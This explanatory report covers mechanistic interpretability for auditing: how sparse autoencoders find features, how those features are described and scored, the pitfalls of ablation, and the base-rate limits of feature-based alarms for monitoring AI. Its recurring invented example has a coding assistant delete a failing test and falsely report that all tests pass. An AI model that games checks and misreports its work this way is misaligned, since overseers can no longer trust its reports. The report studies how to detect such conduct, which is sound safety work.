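# What makes a learned feature grounded, and which tests an auditor should require

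## What is a learned feature, and what would make it grounded?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computations, rather than its outputs alone. Researchers often describe a language model's internal state as a mixture of features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is proposed to represent one concept, such as "green" or "concealment", or to perform one job. Interest in features is partly practical, because a model that deceives its users may produce text that looks honest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. An auditor who wants to rely on a feature for such monitoring has to know whether it reflects something in the model, or is an artefact of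 the method that found it or a label that a reader attached too quickly.

### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers called activations for each token. The main list, the residual stream, runs through the whole model, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Every layer includes a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), whose hidden units are the model's neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming activations, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to the resulting value.

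A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can look for directions in that space as well as single coordinates. A direction is a fixed list of weights. To measure how far the activations lie along it, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If a direction stood for "green", the total would be large on a sentence about grass and near zero on one about tax law. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they suit only some concepts. It finds support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one.

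Neurons are the obvious first candidates for features because they exist without training a second network to look for them. But many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a reader learns very little from knowing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

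One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, and the slight interference between them does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still unproven for large language models, and Bricken and colleagues show that a neuron can mix concepts without it. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and face four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours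 the mixed neuron.

Many researchers stopped interpreting neurons one at a time and began to learn a dictionary, a long list of directions chosen so that a few of them at a time add up to the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from eight billion samples of activity in a 512-neuron layer. Some researchers now argue for going back to single neurons.

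### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations for one token and z is a much longer list with one entry per feature, the strength at which that feature is active. The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the weights with which one feature responds to h, b_enc holds an offset for each feature, and σ is a function that turns most entries into zeros, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds, and ĥ is the sum of those directions,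 weighted by z, plus a constant b_dec. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, in the simplest case by adding up the entries of z, and α sets the weight of this penalty. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and instead keeps only the K largest entries of z for each token. The main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, on the small language model GPT-2, uses a dictionary of 16,384 features and a K of 64.

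A toy case with two activations and three features makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the model represents a tree as (3, 0), a sidewalk as (0, 4), and a tree beside a sidewalk as (3, 4), and suppose that training has produced this dictionary, with b_dec at zero:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Encoder offset | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "tree" | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2, "sidewalk" | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
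| 3, "tree by a sidewalk" | (1.7, 1.25) | −5.2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

When the encoder receives h = (3, 4), feature 1 gets 3 − 4 = −1, which σ turns into 0. Feature 2 gets −6 + 4 = −2, which also becomes 0. Feature 3 gets 5.1 + 5 − 5.2 = 4.9. So z = (0, 0, 4.9), and the decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 0.98 and the loss is 0.99.

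The same input can also be written as z = (3, 4, 0), "tree" plus "sidewalk", which reconstructs it perfectly but incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The compound feature therefore has the lower loss, although its reconstruction is slightly worse. An activation of 5 would make that reconstruction exact but raise the loss to 1.00, so the penalty also pulls the activation a little below its true size. As a result, the "tree" feature fires on a lone tree but not on a tree beside a sidewalk, which a reader would not expect from its label. The compound feature may also exist only because it reduces the penalty. The model may treat tree-lined streets as a distinct concept or merely add a tree to a sidewalk, and the vector (3, 4) and the loss would be the same in both cases.

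### Firing and effect

The encoder alone determines whether a feature fires, and what the feature adds to the activations at a given strength depends only on the decoder. If someone changed the decoder direction of "tree" from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the feature would fire on exactly the same inputs as before but add "sidewalk" to the activations. Training rules out a mismatch this large because it would worsen the reconstruction, but it does not force the encoder and decoder to agree.

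The encoder weights and decoder direction already differ in the toy dictionary. Their agreement can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For "tree" it is 0.71, because the encoder needs a negative weight to keep the feature from activating on tree-lined sidewalks. The two also differ in real dictionaries. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 in autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers, and clearly lower values throughout for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 for a dictionary of text embeddings and finds the lowest agreement among features with close neighbours. That fits the toy case, because the more a feature resembles others, the more its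 encoder has to rely on what distinguishes it from them.

Ablation removes a feature from the activations, by subtracting the feature's strength times its decoder direction, to see what changes in the output. Liu and Deng conclude that it can therefore support a claim about what the feature does but cannot check a claim about what switches the feature on. The reverse holds for collecting the texts on which a feature fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature with a clear activation description may have a weak or unexpected effect.

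### What "grounded" could mean

The word "feature" has no single meaning in this literature. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and influences how the model expresses it. Under that definition, a direction that failed an ablation test would not be a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls any subspace of the model's representations a feature and leaves its meaning to be determined by experiment. The second definition is safer for an auditor, because calling something a feature then doesn't imply that its meaning has been established. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.

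"Grounded" has no agreed technical definition either. Here, a feature is more grounded the stronger the evidence that it reflects something in the model, and not only the method that found it or the label a reader gave it. Researchers more often use narrower terms, which are easy to confuse with one another.

"Canonical" is the most demanding term. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and no member breaks down into smaller parts. The term describes a whole dictionary, so a single feature can be well grounded even if its dictionary is far from canonical.

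"Atomic" on its own concerns the parts of a representation, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the term a precise form. Suppose a model builds every representation from a fixed list of directions, using at most K of them for any one input, and the inputs cover the combinations richly enough. The paper proves that any shorter list that still describes every input exactly must use at least 2K directions for some input. For example, a speaker who has a word for "sidewalktree" but none for "tree" has to describe a tree in a field as something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", and so gains nothing over a speaker with the two plain words. The theorem describes what atoms would be like if they exist, and Peng and colleagues treat their existence as something to test.

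"Faithful" usually describes an explanation rather than a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls an explanation mechanistically faithful if it identifies computations that the original model uses. It distinguishes this from whether a feature's description predicts its behaviour and whether the feature is useful for some task. For example, a feature can sort film reviews by sentiment very well even if the model doesn't use that feature to judge sentiment.

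"Causal" is the word most easily overstated. Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions by the kind of evidence they need, using refusal (a model declining a harmful request) as their example. If a classifier can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there matters under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that those activations are the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack. A claim about a single reply, that the model would have refused had this activation been different, needs even stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues add that a part can matter to a behaviour while its role, the operation it performs, remains unknown.

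Finally, calling a feature "universal" is a claim about more than one model. Barez and colleagues describe a weak form of the claim, in which separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, possibly in different internal codes. In the strong form, the representations themselves converge. A feature can be universal in either sense without having the other virtues. For example, every model might track some property of text, such as its typeface markup, that hardly ever affects an answer.

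### Four tests

Researchers have four main ways of gathering evidence that a feature is grounded.

The first uses inputs. Researchers collect texts on which the feature fires, describe what those texts have in common, and check whether the description predicts which new texts will make the feature fire.

The second uses alteration. Researchers remove the feature (ablation) or strengthen it (steering) and compare the model's output before and after.

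Third, researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point or with a different dictionary size, and look for a feature with nearly the same decoder direction. If they find none, the feature may reflect the original training run more than the model.

The last is comparison across models, in which researchers look for a matching feature in a separately trained network. A match suggests that the feature reflects something in the data or the task rather than a quirk of one network.

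### Four uses in an audit

How much of this evidence an auditor needs depends on what the feature is for. This report divides the uses into four: a lead, an alarm, an explanation and a clearance. The division is introduced here, as the literature has no standard list. The closest published scheme is a table in which Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim: what a feature means, what it predicts, what part it plays in the mechanism, and whether it can control behaviour. The table does not cover the claim that something is absent, which is often the claim an auditor most wants to make.

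In an invented case, an auditor examines a coding assistant before its release and trains a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers. One feature fires most strongly on passages in which somebody hides something, such as a clerk shredding a ledger, a spy lying to a border guard, or a patient keeping a diagnosis from the family. The auditor labels it "concealment". Later, during a trial task, the assistant deletes a failing software test and reports that every test passes, and the feature fires on the word "passes".

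An auditor who uses the feature as a lead has to assume only that transcripts on which it fires are more worth reading than transcripts picked at random. If one flagged transcript in fifty contains misconduct, compared with one in a thousand overall, the feature is useful even if its label is wrong and it really responds to talk of records and files. When a lead fails, the auditor finds out by reading and loses some hours. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to this kind of exploration.

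A feature used as an alarm has to be right at a known rate. The auditor is claiming that, in the traffic the assistant will meet after release, the feature fires on most cases of concealment (its sensitivity) and stays inactive on most other text (its specificity). Suppose the assistant writes a million replies a day, of which 100 conceal something, and the feature has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. It will catch 90 of the 100 but also fire on 9,999 replies that conceal nothing, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. Many of the false alarms will be triggered by surprise parties, detective stories and code that hides a menu. The feature does not have to influence the model to work as an alarm.

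To use the feature as an explanation is to claim that the assistant misreported the tests because of what this feature carries. That claim could be false even if the feature were a perfect alarm, because other features might produce the false report while the "concealment" feature registers it and contributes nothing. A developer who trusted the explanation and suppressed the feature would then disable a working alarm without changing the behaviour.

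A clearance reverses the inference. The feature stayed inactive through ten thousand trial tasks, so the auditor concludes that the assistant concealed nothing. Auditors need such evidence. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the jobs where mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But a feature can stay inactive for many reasons. The trial tasks may have given the assistant no reason to hide anything. The dictionary may have no feature for the kind of concealment that matters, which then ends up in the reconstruction error. Or a narrower feature, such as "hiding a failed test", may fire in place of the general one, as the compound feature fired in place of "tree" in the toy dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against inferring from an inactive feature that the information is absent.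 An auditor can notice a poor lead because it wastes time and a noisy alarm because it annoys people, but a false clearance produces no such sign of the error.

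## Do the inputs that activate a feature show what it represents?

The auditor in the invented case chose the label "concealment" after reading the passages that most strongly activated the feature. Researchers interpret most features this way, but a dictionary can hold a million of them, so language models now do most of the reading. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2.

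### From passages to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, that many later studies use. They first run the model and its autoencoder over ten million tokens of text and record where each feature fires and how strongly. For each feature, they then give 40 short passages, with the activating tokens marked, to a language model called the explainer and ask it to describe the pattern briefly. One feature fired on "return", "retreat" and "circle back", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, a scorer, also a language model, uses the description to predict where else the feature fires. Describing a million features costs about $200, and scoring costs more.

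Three kinds of score are common. In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, so a description scores well if it picks out the right tokens. In detection, the scorer sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A description scores well if it picks out the right kind of passage, even if the scorer can't identify which word matters. In fuzzing, researchers mark tokens in each passage, sometimes the activating ones and sometimes random others, and the scorer judges whether the marks are correct. A description can score well on fuzzing if it names the right words but ignores their context.

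All three methods tend to pass descriptions that are too broad. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explainer might describe it as "the word 'stop'". Researchers have usually run simulation on passages that activate the feature, where a scorer that marks every "stop" is nearly always right. Detection also includes other passages, but few passages drawn at random contain "stop", so the scorer correctly rejects most of them. In fuzzing, the wrong marks fall on random words, so the description passes again. Only passages with "stop" in other contexts would expose the mistake.

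Sometimes the dataset contains no such passages. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the explainer will miss the condition, and its description will still get a perfect score. In the paper's comparison of descriptions with exact text patterns, about half the descriptions were near perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

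One remedy is to have a language model write new passages from the description and see whether the feature fires on them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that this generation test favours descriptions that are slightly too narrow, while detection favours those that are slightly too broad, so the two complement each other. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give an example where the two tests give different results. A feature that responded to the expression "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". The passages that activated it most mentioned belts, so the description did well on natural text, but newly written passages about belts did not reliably activate the feature.

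Puri and colleagues also examined neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B that already had simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score were hardly better on the other measures and were worse on purity, which is whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. In a comparison by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings, at a rank correlation of 0.69 against about 0.6 for the other two scores. But EleutherAI found on inspection that its scorer could not recognise the wrongly marked passages, which fuzzing needs to test precision.

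### Weaker activations and other datasets

A feature's strongest activations are a small and unusually consistent part of its behaviour. To measure how this affects descriptions of features, Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of several hundred features. For each feature, they used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 that did not. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were good at excluding non-activating passages but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range covered more activations, though some were too vague to be informative.

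Even the passages that activate a feature strongly can have more than one theme. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues took 1,000 passages from the top one per cent of a unit's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had a language model describe each group. One GPT-2 neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic responded to a wide range of unrelated concepts.

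Describing a feature more carefully doesn't necessarily earn the description a better score. In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 50 automated descriptions of features from Gemma-2-2B and found fault with 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of features that are easier to understand by their effect on the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. They then had experienced researchers describe 27 features after testing them with their own prompts. The researchers' descriptions scored 58 per cent on detection, while the automated ones scored 85 per cent. For one feature, the description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent, while a fuller one that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent.

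Parkhamchuk and Payne think the researchers' descriptions were more accurate and the scorer handled the qualifications in them badly. Weaker activations, more than 98 per cent of the total, looked much noisier than the strongest ones, and a description that tries to account for them is harder to apply. The sample is small, and the team set its own criteria for a good description. Still, the result is a reason for auditors to be cautious about choosing features by score, because the score may favour a simple description of the strongest activations over a messier description of all of them.

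The pattern in a feature's top-activating inputs can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single coordinates of the final-layer activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern would have seemed a convincing label to researchers who looked at only that dataset. Across four datasets, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

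Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 per cent of the coordinates and 82 per cent of the random directions, but in only 14 per cent of sentence sets drawn at random. The researchers attribute the patterns largely to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction when the dataset changes.

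Sparse autoencoders and better explainers have not removed this dependence on the choice of text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between features that persisted across these changes. For detection, the most stable score overall, the share was 15 per cent in Pythia and 41 per cent in Apertus when they changed the text collection. When they drew different passages from the same collection, the shares were 18 and 7 per cent. Replacing the explainer reduced the share much less.

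The average detection score in Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across collections, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. Some dependence on the collection is legitimate, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain the disagreement between two collections of general web text, or between two draws from the same collection. Each collection contributed only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so larger samples might make the scores more stable. Until someone shows that they do, a list of a model's "most interpretable" features from a single run is weak evidence about any feature on it.

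### Cases that a feature misses

Reading the passages that activate a feature doesn't reveal similar passages that fail to activate it. If the feature is used as an alarm, these misses matter as much as false alarms. They are hard to identify from a description of the feature, because when a passage fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, either the feature or the description may be wrong.

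In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this problem by leaving the description out. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, ask it to write ten more of the same kind, and count how many of the new ones activate the feature. To check that the new passages were fair tests, they asked human judges to compare them with the originals without knowing which kind they were looking at. The judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that activated it.

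Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. But some features with high interpretability scores had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 per cent) fired on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which these numbers do not support. One known cause of the misses is that a more specific feature fires instead, as "tree by a sidewalk" did in the toy dictionary.

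The averages may overstate the sensitivity of the features an auditor cares about. Tian and colleagues tested only features that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and still fired when they shortened the passages. This excluded 79 per cent of features in the largest dictionaries. Two million tokens make about 15,600 passages of 128 tokens, so a concept that occurs in one passage in 10,000 would appear once or twice, and a feature that fired only on that concept would be excluded. The method also tests features on new passages that resemble the known examples, so a "concealment" feature might fire on every new story about clerks and spies but miss a coding assistant that hides a failed test.

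### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, start with random weights. A method for finding what a model has learned should find much less in a transformer before training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) tests whether this holds for the standard pipeline.

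They used Pythia, a family of openly published models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the finished model and on three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with a random number of typical size. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. As a control on which the pipeline should fail, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before. They then described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

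In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smaller models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on the word "trainers", both for people who coach and for a brand of shoe. In a fully randomised version, another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, the film character. This second feature detects a single token, but the explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, which would be a plausible label for an abstract feature.

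Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield features like these. The first is that text already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries, such as the words or topics present, and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

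Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an autoencoder may be able to recover it. The second possible reason is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, autoencoders reconstructed the output from a few features almost as well as when the input was sparse. They found some support for both explanations in these toy models but did not determine which matters more in a transformer.

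The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has captured something the model learned. As Heap and colleagues state, it doesn't show that trained and random models have the same features. They also measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, while features in the random versions stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An auditor can therefore easily check whether a feature fires on varied tokens. A "concealment" feature that fires on shredding, lying and keeping quiet is harder to explain by random weights than one that fires on the word "secret".

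A second control keeps the trained model but makes part of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the encoder weights at random values in one version, so that training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder direction. In other versions they fixed the decoder directions, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these constrained autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. The version with limited movement is not entirely random, because training can still turn a direction by about 37 degrees. But with a gap of only 0.03, a high score is weak evidence that training found the right features.

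### When the concept is rare

Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 10,000, and the auditor knows for certain that a feature fires on 90 per cent of the passages that contain it and on 0.1 per cent of the rest. This false-alarm rate is one tenth of the rate in the earlier coding assistant example.

A balanced detection test might use 1,000 passages with the concept and 1,000 without. The feature fires on 900 of the first group and on about one of the second. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90 and 99.9 per cent, or about 95 per cent, and nearly every firing in the test is genuine. In ten million passages of ordinary text, the same feature behaves like this:

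| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 firings are genuine, or about 8 per cent. In general, if p is the share of passages that contain the concept, s the feature's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share of firings that are genuine is

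ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The balanced test sets p to one half, and in ordinary text p is 0.0001.

This feature is excellent for choosing which passages to read, since one flagged passage in twelve is a real case, compared with one in 10,000 overall. But if it were used to block replies or suspend the assistant, it would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the feature caught every case, only 9 per cent of its firings would be right. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. The auditor might achieve that by counting only strong activations, but would then miss more cases.

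A small balanced test can't measure a rate that low. If each test used 100 passages that lack the concept, the feature in the example would produce no false alarms in nine tests out of ten. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 11,000, an auditor needs about 33,000 such passages, and the feature must not fire on any of them.

The detection score in the automated pipeline has a different weakness, because it selects passages by whether the feature fires rather than by whether they contain the concept. If researchers sample from all firings, including weak ones, the false alarms in the example would show up as passages that don't fit the description. But the missed cases would almost never show up, because there are only 100 of them among the almost ten million passages on which the feature is inactive, and a sample of 100 inactive passages is very unlikely to include one.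 This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found features with high interpretability scores and very low sensitivity.

### Leads and measured alarms

Input evidence takes little enough effort to collect that an auditor can use it to find leads across a whole dictionary. The auditor can search a million descriptions for words such as "hide", "pretend" or "test", then read the passages behind the matches, including some with weak activations. Descriptions and scores both depend on which passages were sampled, so the procedure is worth repeating on a second sample and on text from the audit itself. A search by description will miss features whose descriptions are wrong, so the auditor should also look at the features that activate on transcripts already considered suspicious.

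An auditor has to measure an alarm's error rates in the setting where it will run. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) defines the detection score for a stated population of texts, so a score measured on web pages applies only to web pages. For the coding assistant, the population is its own transcripts. People who can't see the feature's activations would label each transcript in a set as concealing something or not. The auditor would choose a threshold on one part of the set and measure the error rates on the rest.

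Real cases of concealment will be scarce, so the auditor can estimate the feature's sensitivity only roughly. If the feature fires on 27 of 30 labelled cases, the estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98. Staged cases can enlarge the sample, but a feature that fires on staged concealment may not fire on real concealment. Ordinary transcripts are plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, provided the auditor reads enough of the flagged transcripts to tell which ones contain concealment.

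Once these rates are known, the description matters much less. A feature with the wrong label can still serve as an alarm, just as it can serve as a lead, but if it responds to something other than concealment, it may stop working when the assistant's traffic changes.

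## How can we tell whether a feature changes what the model does?

A feature may detect a behaviour with very few errors and still contribute nothing to it. To find out whether it contributes, the auditor has to alter the feature while the model runs, because reading more transcripts would not show this.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

Let z_j be the strength of feature j on some token and d_j its decoder direction. Ablation then changes the activations h to

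h′ = h − z_j d_j

In a variant called mean ablation, researchers set the feature's strength to its average instead of zero. Steering adds the direction in an amount α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + α d_j

Researchers also need a number m that summarises the output. They often use the difference between two logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For the coding assistant, m could be the logit of "pass" minus the logit of "fail" at the point where the assistant reports on the tests.

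Ablating the features of a large dictionary one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects from a single run and one backward pass. The gradient ∇m lists how fast m changes as each entry of h changes, and the estimated drop in m from ablating feature j is

attribution_j = z_j (d_j · ∇m)

The attribution estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate until the feature reaches zero. Suppose a feature has a strength z of 5, but later layers respond to it only up to a strength of 3, so that m = min(z, 3). The gradient at 5 is zero, so the attribution is also zero, yet ablation lowers m by 3. If later layers instead respond only to the amount by which the strength exceeds 4, so that m = max(z − 4, 0), the attribution is 5 but ablation lowers m by only 1.

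Even so, the estimate is useful for deciding which features to ablate. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares predicted effects with the measured effects of ablating selected sets of features. In all four models tested, gradients computed on the same prompt predicted the effects better than probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from the activations. OpenAI's latent attribution method is also gradient-based.

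### Necessary, sufficient or used

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. It is used on a particular input if the model's computation on that input runs through it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) links ablation to necessity "on a distribution" and steering to sufficiency "in a context". Both qualifications matter because either result may change with the inputs.

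Even in a simple case, a feature can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the assistant misreports its tests whenever either of two features is active, and both are active now. If we remove only one, the assistant still misreports, so neither is necessary, although each is sufficient and the model may be using both. If the assistant misreports only when both are active, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

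Ablating a single feature can miss a real cause. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, gives two reasons. A dictionary may split a concept among several features, so the others still carry it when one is ablated. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, so information removed at one token can be recovered from another. The study uses steering instead, but acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range of activations.

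Ablation works better for features close to the output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), removing features tied to a single token lowered that token's logit in all eight combinations of model and autoencoder. The effect was 13 to 30 times larger in late layers than in early ones. A feature for "concealment" would probably be harder to test this way than one that directly promotes a single word.

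It is harder to show that the model uses a feature on a given input than to show that the feature can control the model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) separates association and control from sufficiency and use, and tests the last two only at strengths that the feature takes on natural inputs. If the "concealment" feature never exceeds a strength of 8 in ordinary transcripts, an effect at 60 shows that a researcher can control the assistant with it, but not that the assistant's own behaviour ever depends on it. A better test of use would set the feature, at the moment of the false report, to the strength it has in a similar transcript where the assistant reported honestly.

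### Describing a feature by its output

Most automated descriptions of a feature are based on the texts that activate it, so they may not predict what happens when someone alters the feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two methods that take little compute and describe features by their effect on the model's output.

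The first, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction as if it were the model's final activation. A language model ends by normalising its last activations and multiplying them by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Applied to the feature's direction, the same step gives

w = W_U LayerNorm(d_j)

The tokens that the feature promotes most directly have the highest values in w, and those it suppresses have the lowest. An explainer model writes a description of the feature from the top and bottom 50 tokens. VocabProj does not run the model being studied, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers.

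The second method, TokenChange, does intervene on the feature. The researchers ran the model on 32 random prompts, ran it again with the feature fixed at a high strength, and averaged the change in each token's logit. The explainer then described the feature from the tokens whose logits changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with the usual ones in two evaluations. The input evaluation was a generation test, with five new sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output evaluation, they amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

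Input-based descriptions usually did better on the input evaluation, and output-based descriptions usually did better on the output evaluation, often by large margins. Combining the two worked best overall, and for Gemma-2 it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent in both evaluations.

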